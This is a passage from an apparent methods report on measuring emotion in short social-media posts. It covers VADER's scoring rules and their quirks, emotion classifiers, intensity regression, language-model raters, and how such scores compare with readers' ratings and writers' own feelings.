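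The match is less exact for exclamation marks. Raters' scores rose by 0.291 from a full stop to one mark, by 0.215 for a second mark and by 0.208 for a third. The code adds 0.292 for each mark, so three marks add 0.876, compared with 0.714 in the raters' scores. The example tweet suggests a further mismatch. Its variation with "one" exclamation mark has one after each of its two sentences, so the code adds 0.584 for a change that raters put at about half that. Similarly, the variation in capitals has two capitalised words, and the code adds 0.733 to each one that is in the lexicon. A post with several capitalised words or several exclamatory sentences therefore gets more emphasis than the experiment supports.

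The remaining constants have weaker support. The experiment's published results don't cover negation, *but* or question marks, and Hutto and Gilbert don't explain where −0.74 comes from. They state the 50% changes around *but* without reporting a test of that size. The values may be sensible, but a researcher shouldn't describe all of VADER's rules as measured experimentally.

### The pos, neu and neg proportions

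Alongside the compound score, VADER outputs three numbers called pos, neu and neg, which add up to 1. Each positive or negative word counts as the size of its adjusted score plus 1, and each word with a score of 0 counts as 1. The program adds the exclamation-mark bonus to the larger of the positive and negative totals, then divides each of the three totals by their sum.

In "The food here is good", VADER counts the positive word, "good", as 2.9 and the other four words as 1 each. Pos is 2.9 ÷ 6.9, or 0.42, neu is 0.58 and neg is 0. Pos is not the share of positive words, which is 0.2 here, although vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* describes the three scores as proportions of the text that fall in each category.

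VADER's pos, neu and neg scores reflect negation, although a later copy of the program's documentation, in Ecosyste.ms' *vadersentiment*, states that they leave out the rules for negation, degree words and punctuation. In the example output on the same page, "VADER is not smart, handsome, nor funny" has a pos of 0 and a neg of 0.646, which is only possible if the program has already reversed the three positive words.

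The proportions can also move in the opposite direction from the compound score. Adding *very* to "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny" raises the compound score from 0.8316 to 0.8545 but lowers pos from 0.746 to 0.701. *Very* strengthens both *smart* and *handsome*, which adds 0.57 to the positive total, but it also adds 1 to the neutral total because it counts as a neutral word.

### Longer texts get more extreme scores

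The compound score depends on the sum of the word scores, with no division by the number of words. More emotion words therefore push it towards the ends of the scale, even if the text is no more emotional per sentence. For words worth 1.9 each:

| Number of words worth 1.9 | s | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.98 |

The compound score stops distinguishing between texts when they are as long as a conversation. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, found that 99.2% of transcripts of about 2,800 words had a compound score of 1, compared with 4.7% of texts of about 480 words. The formula never quite reaches 1, so these must be rounded scores. Any sum of word scores above about 39 rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places, and 21 words scored at 1.9 each are enough to reach it.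 Ordinary conversation contains slightly more positive than negative words, and over thousands of words that surplus is enough to push the score to its maximum.

Length affects the compound scores of short posts too. Suppose people write 20-word posts containing one emotion word with a valence of 1.9, and model A writes 40-word posts containing two such words. Emotion words are equally common in both and have the same average valence, but the human posts score 0.44 and model A's score 0.70. A reader might well find a longer cheerful post somewhat more cheerful, but the formula isn't designed to make the score grow at the same rate as a reader's impression. A table of compound scores should therefore include the average post length for each source.

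One remedy is to score each sentence separately and average the results, as a demonstration in the original package does for longer texts. This also prevents a *not* in one sentence from reversing a word in the next. But it weakens the *but* rule, because *but* can no longer reduce the weight of anything in an earlier sentence. One of the package's own examples, "Today only kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol", scores 0.5249 as a single text, according to PyPI. Scored separately, the two sentences get −0.36 and 0.57, which average 0.11. In the single score, *But* halves the weight of the complaint, and the exclamation mark after *sux* adds emphasis to the positive total. When the text is split, the exclamation mark emphasizes the complaint instead.

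Averaging sentence scores also lets neutral sentences dilute the result. "The food here is good. We went on Tuesday" scores 0.44 as a whole, but 0.22 when its two sentences are scored separately and averaged. Long sentences still get more extreme scores than short ones, so averaging only partly corrects for length.

Munin and colleagues instead used pos minus neg for their long transcripts. Repeating a text word for word leaves this number unchanged because the emotional and neutral totals grow in proportion. It measures the density of emotion in a text, much like the share of emotion words in a lexicon count, so neutral words lower it. "The food here is good" has a pos minus neg of 0.42 and "The food at the place on the corner is good" has 0.24, though both have a compound score of 0.44. A model will therefore look less positive by pos minus neg if its text uses more words for the same pleasant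 content, and more positive by the compound score if its text contains more pleasant statements.

It is also possible to undo the last step of the calculation and recover the sum:

s = compound × √(15 ÷ (1 − compound²))

A researcher can then divide s by the number of words. This works well for short posts but not for texts whose scores have been rounded to nearly 1. If the three sources rank differently on the compound score, pos minus neg, and the sum per word, differences in length or wordiness probably explain part of the result.

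### The cut-offs between positive, neutral and negative

Researchers often use compound scores to label posts and report the share that are positive. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores between −0.05 and +0.05 as neutral, and the package description on PyPI gives the same limits. The documentation page *About the Scoring* gives −0.5 and +0.5. Both pages cite the published literature for their limits, so the missing zero is probably a typo, but anyone who follows the documentation page will get quite different results.

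"The food here is good" scores 0.44, which is positive with limits of ±0.05 and neutral with limits of ±0.5. A limit of 0.05 requires a sum of only 0.19, so nearly any single listed word is enough to label a post positive or negative. Even "okay" scores 0.23. A limit of 0.5 requires a sum of 2.24, which "great" reaches alone but "good" does not.

The choice of limit can reverse a comparison. Suppose every post from model A scores 0.44, while half of the human posts score 0.62 and half score 0. With a limit of 0.05, 100% of model A's posts and 50% of the human posts count as positive. With a limit of 0.5, the shares are 0% and 50%. The averages, 0.44 for model A and 0.31 for people, do not depend on the limit. A paper that reports shares should therefore state both its limits and the averages.

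### Differences between versions

VADER exists in several versions that can score the same post differently. The original package and the NLTK copy are both in Python, and other programmers have translated the original into other languages, including Rust (Docs.rs' *vader_sentiment 0.1.0*). Where the Rust version differs from the NLTK copy, the difference may come from the original package or from the translator.

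The documentation confirms that the original package translates emoji into words before scoring them, while the NLTK code has no such step and ignores emoji. This difference matters when comparing sources that use different amounts of emoji.

The NLTK code and the Rust translation also treat repeated words differently. For each word, the NLTK code finds the first occurrence and uses the context there. In "The food was not good but the wine was good", it treats both occurrences of *good* as negated and gives a score of −0.59. The Rust translation uses the context of each occurrence and gives 0.48. Posts often repeat words, so this difference could affect many scores.

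The two also disagree on some phrases and on punctuation:

- The Rust translation does not treat *without* as a negation in "without doubt", and the NLTK code does.
- *Incredible* and *tremendous* are degree words in the Rust translation, so they have no valence of their own there. The NLTK list has only *incredibly* and *tremendously*.
- The NLTK code strips up to three exclamation marks from the end of a word. With four, it fails to find the word at all, so "The food here is good!!!!" scores 0, where the Rust rules give 0.62.

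Older releases also give different scores. The example page in the documentation gives 0.2228 for "Today only kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol", not 0.5249. The calculation gives the lower figure without the *but* rule, so the older program evidently did not apply the rule to *But* with a capital letter. Notes to an R version, on R-universe, describe a similar correction. A number in a post written entirely in capitals used to make the program treat the post as mixed case and add emphasis to its emotion words.

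A methods section therefore needs the package name and version number to identify the calculation, because citing "VADER" alone doesn't. With these, a reader can recompute the scores on the same posts.

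## Scoring emotion with trained classifiers and language models

Word lists and rules fix in advance how much each word counts. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and a language-model rater needs only written instructions. Both can take context into account. Mohammad contrasts "Mary hugged her daughter before going to work" with "The pipeline hugged the state border", where *hugged* carries almost no emotion. A lexicon gives *hugged* the same score in both, while a classifier can score the sentences differently. However, nobody can redo a classifier's calculation by hand.

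### From a post to seven numbers

Jochen Hartmann released a widely used emotion classifier in 2022 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its description, *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, lists seven labels: Ekman's six emotions plus neutral. The classifier scores a post in four steps.

1. Split the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these through the encoder, a neural network whose layers repeatedly adjust each token's numbers according to the other tokens. This is how *not* can change the effect of *good*.
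3. Combine the result into one raw score per label. A raw score, z, can be any positive or negative number.
4. Convert the raw scores into class probabilities between 0 and 1.

The last step usually takes one of two forms. Softmax makes the labels compete:

probability of a label = e^z for that label ÷ (sum of e^z over all labels)

The probabilities then add up to 1. For "I love this!", Hartmann's classifier gives joy 0.977, and the other six labels share the remaining 0.023. Sigmoid judges each label alone:

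probability of a label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Developers use sigmoid when a text can have several labels at once. The table applies both formulas to a classifier with three labels.

| Raw scores for anger, fear, joy | Anger by softmax | Anger by sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1, −3, −3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The first two rows have the same raw score for anger, but the softmax probability of anger is half as large in the second because that post also expresses fear. The third row has a much lower raw score for anger than the first but the same softmax probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores.

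### What the example classifier learned from

Hartmann took DistilRoBERTa, a small encoder already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further, on texts labelled by emotion. The texts came from six datasets of tweets, Reddit comments, students' accounts of their own emotions and television dialogue. Hartmann used 2,811 texts per label, nearly 20,000 in all, and held back a fifth for testing. The classifier chose the right label for 66% of the test texts, compared with 14% for random guessing.

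Only three of the six training datasets contain neutral texts, and the set of students' accounts is not one of them. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat first-person stories as emotional whatever they express, which could affect its scores for the 15,000 posts.

Training on an equal number of texts per label also inflates the scores of rare emotions. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) sorted about 54,000 comments from GoEmotions, one of Hartmann's six datasets, into the same seven labels and counted 17,716 neutral comments but only 814 that expressed fear. If a classifier trained on equal numbers gives a comment 0.50 for fear and 0.50 for neutral, the probability of fear at those rates would be about 0.04.

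### Why a class probability is not an intensity

Training penalizes a classifier by −ln(p) for each text, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.50 and 0.02 when p is 0.98. Mildly annoyed and furious texts both have the label *anger*, so training pushes the probability of anger towards 1 for both. The trained classifier can therefore give an anger probability of 0.98 to both "The printer has jammed again, how annoying" and "I am so furious I could scream".

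The score indicates how clearly a post belongs in the category. If the classifier is well calibrated, people would label as angry about 98 of every 100 posts that score 0.98 for anger. The average anger probability over model A's 5,000 posts is therefore a rough estimate of the share of its posts that readers would call angry. It does not measure how strong the anger is, although one comparison of human and model posts about climate change treated such probabilities as intensity.

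Diallo and colleagues' experiment shows how far classifier scores can differ from people's ratings. They pushed a version of the language model Llama 3 towards a chosen emotion by adding a vector to its internal activations, at increasing strengths. People rated each text from 0 to 7 on each of six emotions, and the researchers also scored the texts with what appears to be Hartmann's classifier.

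As researchers pushed the text towards anger, readers' average anger rating rose from 0.91 to 3.10. The classifier's anger probability rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust probability rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. Readers could rate a text high on both emotions, but softmax makes the classifier's probabilities sum to 1. The classifier erred in the other direction on fear. At the strongest setting, its fear probability was close to the maximum, while readers rated the texts 4.80 out of 7 for fear.

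Sigmoid removes the competition between labels, but the training labels still contain no degrees. Fabozzi and colleagues tested a popular classifier that lets a text have several labels, a fine-tuned version of the encoder RoBERTa, against human intensity ratings from 0 to 100. Agreement was 0.23 for anger, 0.08 for disgust and 0.56 for fear, where 1 is perfect. They used the concordance correlation coefficient:

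agreement = 2ρσ₁σ₂ ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. If two sets correlate perfectly but each has a standard deviation of 20 and their averages are 20 points apart, the result is only 0.67. Some of the poor agreement may therefore come from a mismatch of scale, which a researcher could correct with a sample of rated posts.

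### Training a model on intensity ratings

A classifier can learn to score intensity if people have rated the intensity of its training texts, a method called intensity regression. The encoder stays the same, but the last step outputs a number instead of probabilities for competing labels, and the training penalty is usually the squared difference between that number and the human rating. If readers rated an annoyed post 0.2 and the model gives it 0.9, the penalty is 0.49, so the model can no longer do well by giving every angry post a high score.

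Until 2017 there was little data for training models to score emotion intensity. For *Emotion Intensities in Tweets*, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) searched Twitter for 50 to 100 words per emotion so that the tweets would vary in strength. The anger words, for example, ranged from *peeved* to *fury*. Raters compared the tweets by best-worst scaling, which gave 24 judgements per tweet. The researchers also removed an emotion hashtag such as *#angry* from 1,030 tweets and had both versions rated. Removing the hashtag lowered the intensity score in 79% of the pairs, and the average fell from 0.58 to 0.47. If people use such hashtags more than model A does, a tool that ignores hashtags will miss part of the real difference in intensity between their text and the model's.

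Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez then trained a simple regression to predict the ratings from features of the tweets. When the features came from a single lexicon, the correlation between predictions and ratings, averaged over the four emotions, ranged from 0.19 to 0.53 depending on the lexicon. Using eleven lexicons together raised it to 0.63, and adding word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's typical contexts) raised it to 0.66. They report that the best of 22 systems in the competition on the same data reached 0.747.

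Two of their further tests show the limits of such correlations. When they kept only tweets with a rating of at least 0.5, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.48. The regression was much better at separating weak emotion from strong than at ranking the strong tweets, so it would be a poor way to find model A's angriest posts. A regression trained on fear ratings predicted the intensity of sadness with a correlation of 0.63, almost as well as one trained on sadness, at 0.65. A good correlation for sadness may therefore largely reflect general negativity.

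*SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo Márquez and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2018 competition, which added valence and extended the data to Arabic and Spanish. The best English systems' scores correlated with readers' judgments at about 0.80 for emotion intensity and 0.87 for valence.

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) was a larger successor, with an intensity track in 11 languages. Usually at least five people rated each text, scoring each of six emotions as 0 (absent), 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high). The organisers averaged the scores and rounded up, so an average of 1.2 became 2. In English, the best system reached a correlation of 0.840, compared with 0.641 for the organisers' own fine-tuned RoBERTa. The best results in other languages ranged from 0.650 in Algerian Arabic to 0.925 in Russian.

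The team that won in every language except Amharic combined the outputs of five language models, two of which it had fine-tuned. In Amharic, the winner was a fine-tuned encoder that scored 0.856, compared with 0.781 for the runner-up. Language models now produce most of the best intensity scores, but a smaller model adapted to suitable texts can still beat them.

### Language models as raters

Researchers can also have a general-purpose language model rate each text, without training a classifier. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of texts passed between AI systems, includes a typical prompt. It contains a post and instructions to give the main emotion from a list of five, the intensity of each of the five from 0 to 5, and the overall valence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The model, GPT-oss-20b, had to answer in a fixed format that a program could read, and the program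 made up to three attempts to get a correctly formatted answer.

Every part of such a prompt affects the scores. This one listed five emotions, anger, anxiety, joy, hope and disgust, with no option for sadness or neutral text. A post like "Two years today. I still set a place for her" would have to go under one of the five, perhaps anxiety. Fabozzi and colleagues' prompt defined an intensity of 0 as the absence of an emotion and 100 as its strongest form. The prompt for GPT-oss-20b gave only the range, without defining what a score such as 3 means.

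A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same post may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Researchers therefore ask the model several times and average its answers. This reduces random variation, but averaging ten answers from one model is not equivalent to averaging ratings from ten readers.

In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models answer a survey about how strongly they would express emotions in everyday situations. They put every question to each model 190 times, telling it to answer as a person from a given culture. The answers varied so little that the statistical test from the original human study stopped working, and raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made little difference. The models were not rating texts, but if a model rated texts with as little variation, its average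 score would look far more certain than it is.

Language-model raters have several known faults.

Muhammad and colleagues found that the performance of language models in their competition depended heavily on how teams worded the prompts. The language of the prompt matters too. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues switched the prompts for Latin American personas from Spanish to English, Gemini 2.5 Flash's match with the human results rose from 2 to 6 on a scale from −9 to 9.

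**Model version.** A provider may replace the model behind a product name, and the new version can use the rating scale differently. Fabozzi and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o mini the same prompt and tested how well each recognised the 191 of 295 test phrases that human raters had scored 0 for optimism. On a measure where 100 is perfect, GPT-4 got 94.6 and GPT-4o mini got 15.4, which means GPT-4o mini gave a 0 to only about one in ten of those phrases. If a researcher rated human posts with one of these models and model-generated posts with the other, the choice of rater would create a difference in optimism between the two sets.

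A language model might also rate text that resembles its own output differently from other text. Fabozzi and colleagues' data can't be used to test this, because ChatGPT wrote all the phrases and there were no human-written ones to compare. GPT-4, which comes from the same company as ChatGPT, still had no clear advantage in rating them. Its agreement with human raters on anger was 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the untuned 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, which comes from a different company.

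### How closely the ratings match human ones

Language models' valence ratings are close to people's when the material is simple. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of a standard set of photographs correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. Its ratings varied less between simulated participants than human ratings did between people. The study also found significant correlations for the words in ANEW, but ANEW's ratings have been public since 1999, so they may have been in the model's training data. Neither result shows how well the model would rate a new post.

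In *Sentiment Matters* (Guo, Burke and Griggs, 2025), fifty people talked to simulated self-driving taxis, whose replies GPT-3.5 generated, and then rated how positive those replies had been. Scores from a language model given a simple prompt matched these ratings more closely than scores from TextBlob, a lexicon tool. But each person gave one rating for a whole conversation, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy on single replies.

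The next table shows results for different kinds of tool on the same texts. The three measures of agreement are not comparable with one another, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Texts | Measure of agreement | Word lists and similar tools | Fine-tuned encoders | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabozzi and colleagues: phrases written by ChatGPT, anger | concordance | not tested | 0.23 (class probability), 0.53 (trained on ratings) | 0.65 (GPT-4), 0.80 (fine-tuned Mistral) |
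| The same phrases, fear | concordance | not tested | 0.56 (class probability), 0.42 (trained on ratings) | 0.58 (GPT-4), 0.81 (fine-tuned Mistral) |
| Muhammad and colleagues: English texts, six emotions | correlation | not tested | 0.64 | 0.84 (combination of five models) |
| Gandy and colleagues: YouTube comments, positive or negative | F1 | 0.34 to 0.38 | not tested | 0.13 (ChatGPT 4.0) |

The encoders that Fabozzi and colleagues trained on ratings scored about 0 for arousal and 0.01 for valence, which is usually the easiest quantity to predict. They conclude that encoders like RoBERTa lack the flexibility to score intensity, but this looks more like failed training, perhaps because there were only 706 training phrases. Muhammad and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on 2,768 English texts, reached a respectable 0.64.

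The gains from fine-tuning the language models are more convincing. Training on the 706 phrases raised the larger Mistral's agreement on arousal from 0.49 to 0.74. When Fabozzi and colleagues left fear out of the training, the model still reached 0.71 on fear, compared with 0.58 before fine-tuning. The raters had to imagine saying the phrases and report the emotions they would have felt, while the prompt asked the models to analyse the text, so the two tasks differed slightly.

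The exception in the table comes from *Public Health Discussions on Social Media* (Gandy, Ivanitskaya and colleagues, 2025), which compared ChatGPT 4.0 with VADER, LIWC and the commercial tool T2D on 5,533 comments under news videos about the opioid crisis. Human coders had judged 88% of the comments negative and the rest positive. ChatGPT labelled 98% negative, and needed three attempts to produce usable labels. F1 combines the share of cases a tool finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and here it evidently measures performance on the positive comments.

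ChatGPT's 0.13 comes from one prompt and a model that newer ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence against language models in general. The coders also had an advantage, because they used the surrounding discussion and the video's transcript to judge each comment's attitude to the video or to another comment.

Gandy and colleagues' comparison of the other tools is more useful for the 15,000 posts. VADER was the best at ranking comments. It scored a random positive comment higher than a random negative one about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for LIWC's overall tone score. But VADER was the worst at estimating the overall share of negative comments, which is the kind of figure that a comparison between sources needs. It called only 56% of the comments negative, while LIWC called 82% negative, much closer to the coders' 88%.

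### Choosing a method

Lexicons and VADER take little compute and are easy to check, but they handle context poorly. A ready-made classifier is free to use and handles context better. Its weights don't change, so it will give the same scores next year. However, a researcher can't easily see why a post received its score, and the available labels may not suit the question. Hartmann's seven labels, for example, don't give valence directly. Subtracting the scores for the four negative emotions from the joy score is a possible substitute, but surprise can be positive or negative.

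A model trained on intensity ratings is the better choice for finding which source is most intense, but someone has to provide the ratings. Fabozzi and colleagues had to train and pay their raters, and they fine-tuned their models on three high-end graphics processors. A language-model rater needs neither ratings nor training and can score any emotion the researcher can describe. However, rating each of the 15,000 posts five times takes 75,000 calls to the model, and the paper has to report the exact prompt, model version and temperature. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, researchers can repeat the scoring later using the same version.

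The results should also report the share of failed answers for each source. T2D returned no score for 514 of Gandy and colleagues' comments, about 9%, and its documentation doesn't explain why. When Fabozzi and colleagues' smaller model left out the emotion they had asked for, they recorded a 0, which on their scale means that the emotion is absent. If a rater fails more often on long or oddly formatted posts, and model A writes more of these, recording failures as 0 will make model A's posts seem less emotional than they are.

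Agreement on a benchmark isn't enough to settle the choice, because a benchmark usually mixes or omits the sources that a researcher wants to compare. The correlation used in the shared tasks also ignores constant errors. Suppose a rater scores the joy in every one of model A's posts 0.3 too high on the 0-to-3 scale because of their polite closing phrases. The rater's correlation with readers on model A's posts alone would be the same as without the error, but the error would distort the measured difference in joy between model A's posts and people's.

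Accurate systems do make such constant errors. The organisers of the 2018 competition tested 219 of the submitted systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a word for gender or race, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". About 75% of the systems consistently gave higher intensity scores to one gender or race. If one word unrelated to the emotion can shift a score, so can the many differences in wording between model A's posts and people's. Muhammad and colleagues likewise warn that, in their own data, systems may be unreliable on individual texts and may lose accuracy on a new kind of text. A researcher therefore has to check any of these methods separately on each source's posts.

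## How well scores agree with human readers and with what writers felt

Researchers check an emotion score against what readers find in the text or against what the writer reports having felt. Only readers can provide a reference for all 15,000 posts, because models wrote the posts from two of the three sources. But many well-known uses of these tools treat the scores as measures of people's feelings. Some tests of that assumption also used far more posts than the tests against readers, so they give the best evidence on which errors disappear when researchers average thousands of scores.

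### VADER's test by its own makers

VADER's reputation comes largely from the test in the paper that introduced it. Hutto and Gilbert collected 4,000 tweets from Twitter's public timeline and added 200 they wrote to include features such as capitals and degree words. Twenty people rated the tweets from −4 to +4. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average rating, compared with 0.888 for a single rater's scores. When Hutto and Gilbert sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER reached an F1 of 0.96 and individual raters 0.84, so they reported that VADER outperforms individual people.

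The correct answer in this test is the average rating from 20 people, so a rater who reads an ambiguous tweet differently from the group counts as wrong. VADER can therefore score higher than individual raters without being better at interpreting tweets.

A single rater is also a low bar. If any two raters correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

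A correlation of 0.888 between one rater and the group implies that any two raters' scores correlated at about 0.8. The averages of two separate groups of 20 would then correlate at about 0.99. VADER's correlation of 0.88 is about the same as a single reader's but well below that of the panel it might replace. Readers make different mistakes, which partly cancel in an average, while VADER makes the same mistake whenever the same phrase comes up.

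Some features of the design favoured VADER. The same team built the tool and the reference ratings, and the people who rated the tweets went through the same screening as those who rated the lexicon. Raters had to score at least 80% on a reading test, then match known average ratings at least 90% of the time in a training session. Hutto and Gilbert discarded a batch of 25 ratings if the rater strayed too far from the known averages on three of its five hidden test items, and they paid a bonus for staying close to the group. These precautions keep out careless workers, but they also exclude attentive people with unusual readings and train the rest towards a shared norm. Untrained readers would probably agree less with one another and with VADER. VADER was also likely to do well on the made-up tweets, which were written to display its own rules, but they are under 5% of the sample.

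Hutto and Gilbert also added VADER's rules to the other word lists and trained models they compared. This raised the correlation with readers by 5.2% on average and F1 by 2.1%. Most of VADER's agreement with readers therefore seems to come from its word list, so it matters a great deal whether that list suits each source's vocabulary.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests have mostly given worse results, and the results vary with the kind of text. SentiBench (Filipe Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) compared 24 sentiment tools, including VADER, on 18 sets of labelled texts ranging from tweets to product reviews and news comments. No tool was best on every set, and a tool could do well on one set and badly on another. Most tools also recognised positive texts better than negative ones.

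In 2021 Wouter van Atteveldt, Mariken van der Velden and Mark Boukes compared dictionaries, trained models and human coders on Dutch headlines about the economy. They concluded that none of the dictionaries came close to acceptable validity, and that trained models did much better but still worse than people. Economic headlines are hard for a word list because a phrase like "Unemployment falls" is good news made of two unfavourable words. The study may therefore understate how well dictionaries work on everyday posts.

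Social-media comments can be difficult too. Gandy and colleagues found that VADER gave the same label as the human coders to 74.6% of their YouTube comments. That sounds respectable, but 88% of the comments were negative, so a program that called every comment negative would have matched the coders more often. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance:

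kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

VADER and the coders agreed on 74.6% of the comments, but given how often each used each label, they would agree on 65.9% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.746 − 0.659) ÷ (1 − 0.659), or about 0.25. It was 0.23 for LIWC's tone score, 0.11 for ChatGPT 4.0, and 0.73 between two human coders who labelled the same subset of comments.

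All the tools in this comparison tended to score sarcasm as sincere praise. They also scored many favourable comments about marijuana or kratom, a plant that some commenters credited with getting them off opioids, as negative. Words like *pain* and *overdose*, which are common in these comments, probably caused the errors. VADER did better when Gandy and colleagues left out comments of 100 characters or fewer. A 20-word post is only slightly longer than that, so the 15,000 posts are close to the length at which VADER is weakest.

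In *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, McDonnell, Owen and Bantum (2020) compared LIWC with human coders word by word, using 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. Trained coders marked the words that expressed emotion in context. They marked 1.8% of the words, while the 2015 version of LIWC counted 6.1%. Part of the difference probably arises because the coders had to pick the word that best captured the emotion in a sentence, whereas LIWC counts every listed word.

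That rule doesn't easily explain why the excess was larger for positive words. The coders found as many positive words as negative ones, 0.9% of the text each, while LIWC counted 4.1% as positive and 1.9% as negative. Relying on LIWC would therefore make the group's balanced language look more than twice as positive as negative. The 2001 version of LIWC, which has a much smaller dictionary than newer versions, matched the coders best overall.

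In a smaller study, the lean towards positive scores was enough to turn a negative average positive. Yoon, Broadwell and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Emotional Valence Scores of Twitter Messages from Human Coding and Machine Learning Algorithms*, analysed 249 direct messages from people who had responded to a clinical trial for family carers of people with dementia. The trial had turned many of them away, and some were furious. Three human readers gave the messages an average valence of −1.03 (95% confidence interval −1.50 to −0.55), while three word lists, Afinn, Bing and Syuzhet, gave averages between 0.17 and 0.76. One writer, whose parents had dementia, asked why the trial would exclude anyone who needed help. Readers gave this message −4.2, Afinn gave it 1 and Bing gave it 0. The lists also did not score "get stuffed" as hostile.

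The sample is small and the setting unusual, but the three lexicons agreed well with one another and were all wrong about the average. Three lexicons that all rank model A as the most positive source could likewise all be wrong. Their errors are likely to be similar because makers of lexicons often borrow words from earlier ones, and all lexicons miss complaints that contain no listed word.

### What writers said they felt

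Scores agree less consistently with writers' feelings than with readers' judgments. Munin and colleagues tested five tools on texts whose writers had rated their own feelings. The tools were LIWC, the NRC lexicons, ANEW, VADER and the Lexical Suite, another list of scored words. The table gives the range of correlations for the tools' valence scores.

| Texts | Average length | Correlation with the person's own rating | Correlation with observers' ratings |
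|---|---|---|---|
| 602 written accounts of rejecting someone | 317 words | 0.07 to 0.20 | not collected |
| 193 spoken accounts of very good or very bad events | 479 words | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 3,311 transcripts from conversations between strangers | about 2,780 words | −0.14 to 0.07 | not collected |

Munin and colleagues suggest that a single rating is a poor summary of someone's feelings over a half-hour conversation, or that word scores follow feelings better when a researcher has asked people to describe an emotional event. The spread of feelings in each collection probably affects the results as well. The 602 writers all described an unpleasant kind of event, which limited how much their feelings could differ. The speakers in the 193 recordings described some of the best and worst events of their lives, which even a crude tool can tell apart. Ordinary posts express mostly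 mild emotions, so the higher figures probably overstate how well scores match feelings in them.

The tools were also weaker on specific emotions. In the written accounts, the correlations between the anger, fear and sadness scores and the frustration, worry or hurt that people remembered ranged from 0.05 to 0.29. Munin and colleagues also compared the word scores with software measurements of people's faces and voices. Valence scores correlated weakly with happy faces, at 0.27 or below, and the scores for specific emotions had almost no correlation with the matching expressions. The scores had no consistent relationship with voices. The choice of tool made little difference to these results.

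Even the shortest of these texts averaged about 16 times the length of a 20-word post. In social-media posts, the link with what writers feel is weak. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, LIWC's counts of positive and negative words correlated at about 0.1 to 0.2 with users' answers to a standard questionnaire about their usual emotions.

Such a weak correlation could mean that people don't write what they feel, or that the tool scores their writing incorrectly. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, collected data that can separate these explanations. For a week, 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users repeatedly recorded their feelings, and they rated the emotions in their own recent posts. Their ratings of the posts had a low to moderate correlation with their feelings in daily life. When Panger used LIWC to score the posts instead, the correlation disappeared. The Facebook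 posts were also more positive than their writers' daily lives and the tweets more negative, so the bias in what people choose to express differs between the two platforms.

In four studies, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019, *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*) asked young adults how they felt at several times of day and compared the answers with their Facebook posts. The participants' feelings and their use of emotion words did not predict each other. However, judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt.

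Both studies suggest that posts contain some information about feelings and that counting words loses most of it. Two imperfect steps, from feeling to post and from post to score, are enough to produce this result. Suppose a writer's feeling correlates at 0.3 with the emotion readers find in the post, and readers' ratings correlate at 0.5 with a tool's score. If the score has no other connection with the feeling, they will correlate at 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

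Positive words seem to be a less reliable guide to how writers feel than negative words. *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being* reports that positive expressions on Facebook did not correlate with life satisfaction, while negative expressions from the previous nine to ten months did. One likely reason is that people feel more pressure to sound positive than negative, so a cheerful post reveals less about its writer.

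The most favourable evidence comes from a study that recorded people's mood as they wrote. Pickett, Valdez and colleagues (2024), in *The CareVirtue Digital Journal for Family and Friend Caregivers of People Living...*, analysed 1,555 posts that 51 carers of people with dementia wrote in a digital journal shared with relatives and helpers. With each post, the carer picked one of five faces, from angry to happy. VADER's compound scores rose roughly in line with the faces, although scores for the two worst moods did not differ significantly.

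Post length can't explain this pattern, because posts with the worst mood averaged 92 words and posts with the best mood averaged 86. But the carers wrote for people who needed to know how things were going, and had little reason to hide a bad day. The comparison is also between groups of posts, so it doesn't show how often VADER would be right about a single post. Scores also varied with topic, averaging 0.61 for posts about daily routines and 0.07 for posts about difficult nights.

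### The Facebook experiment

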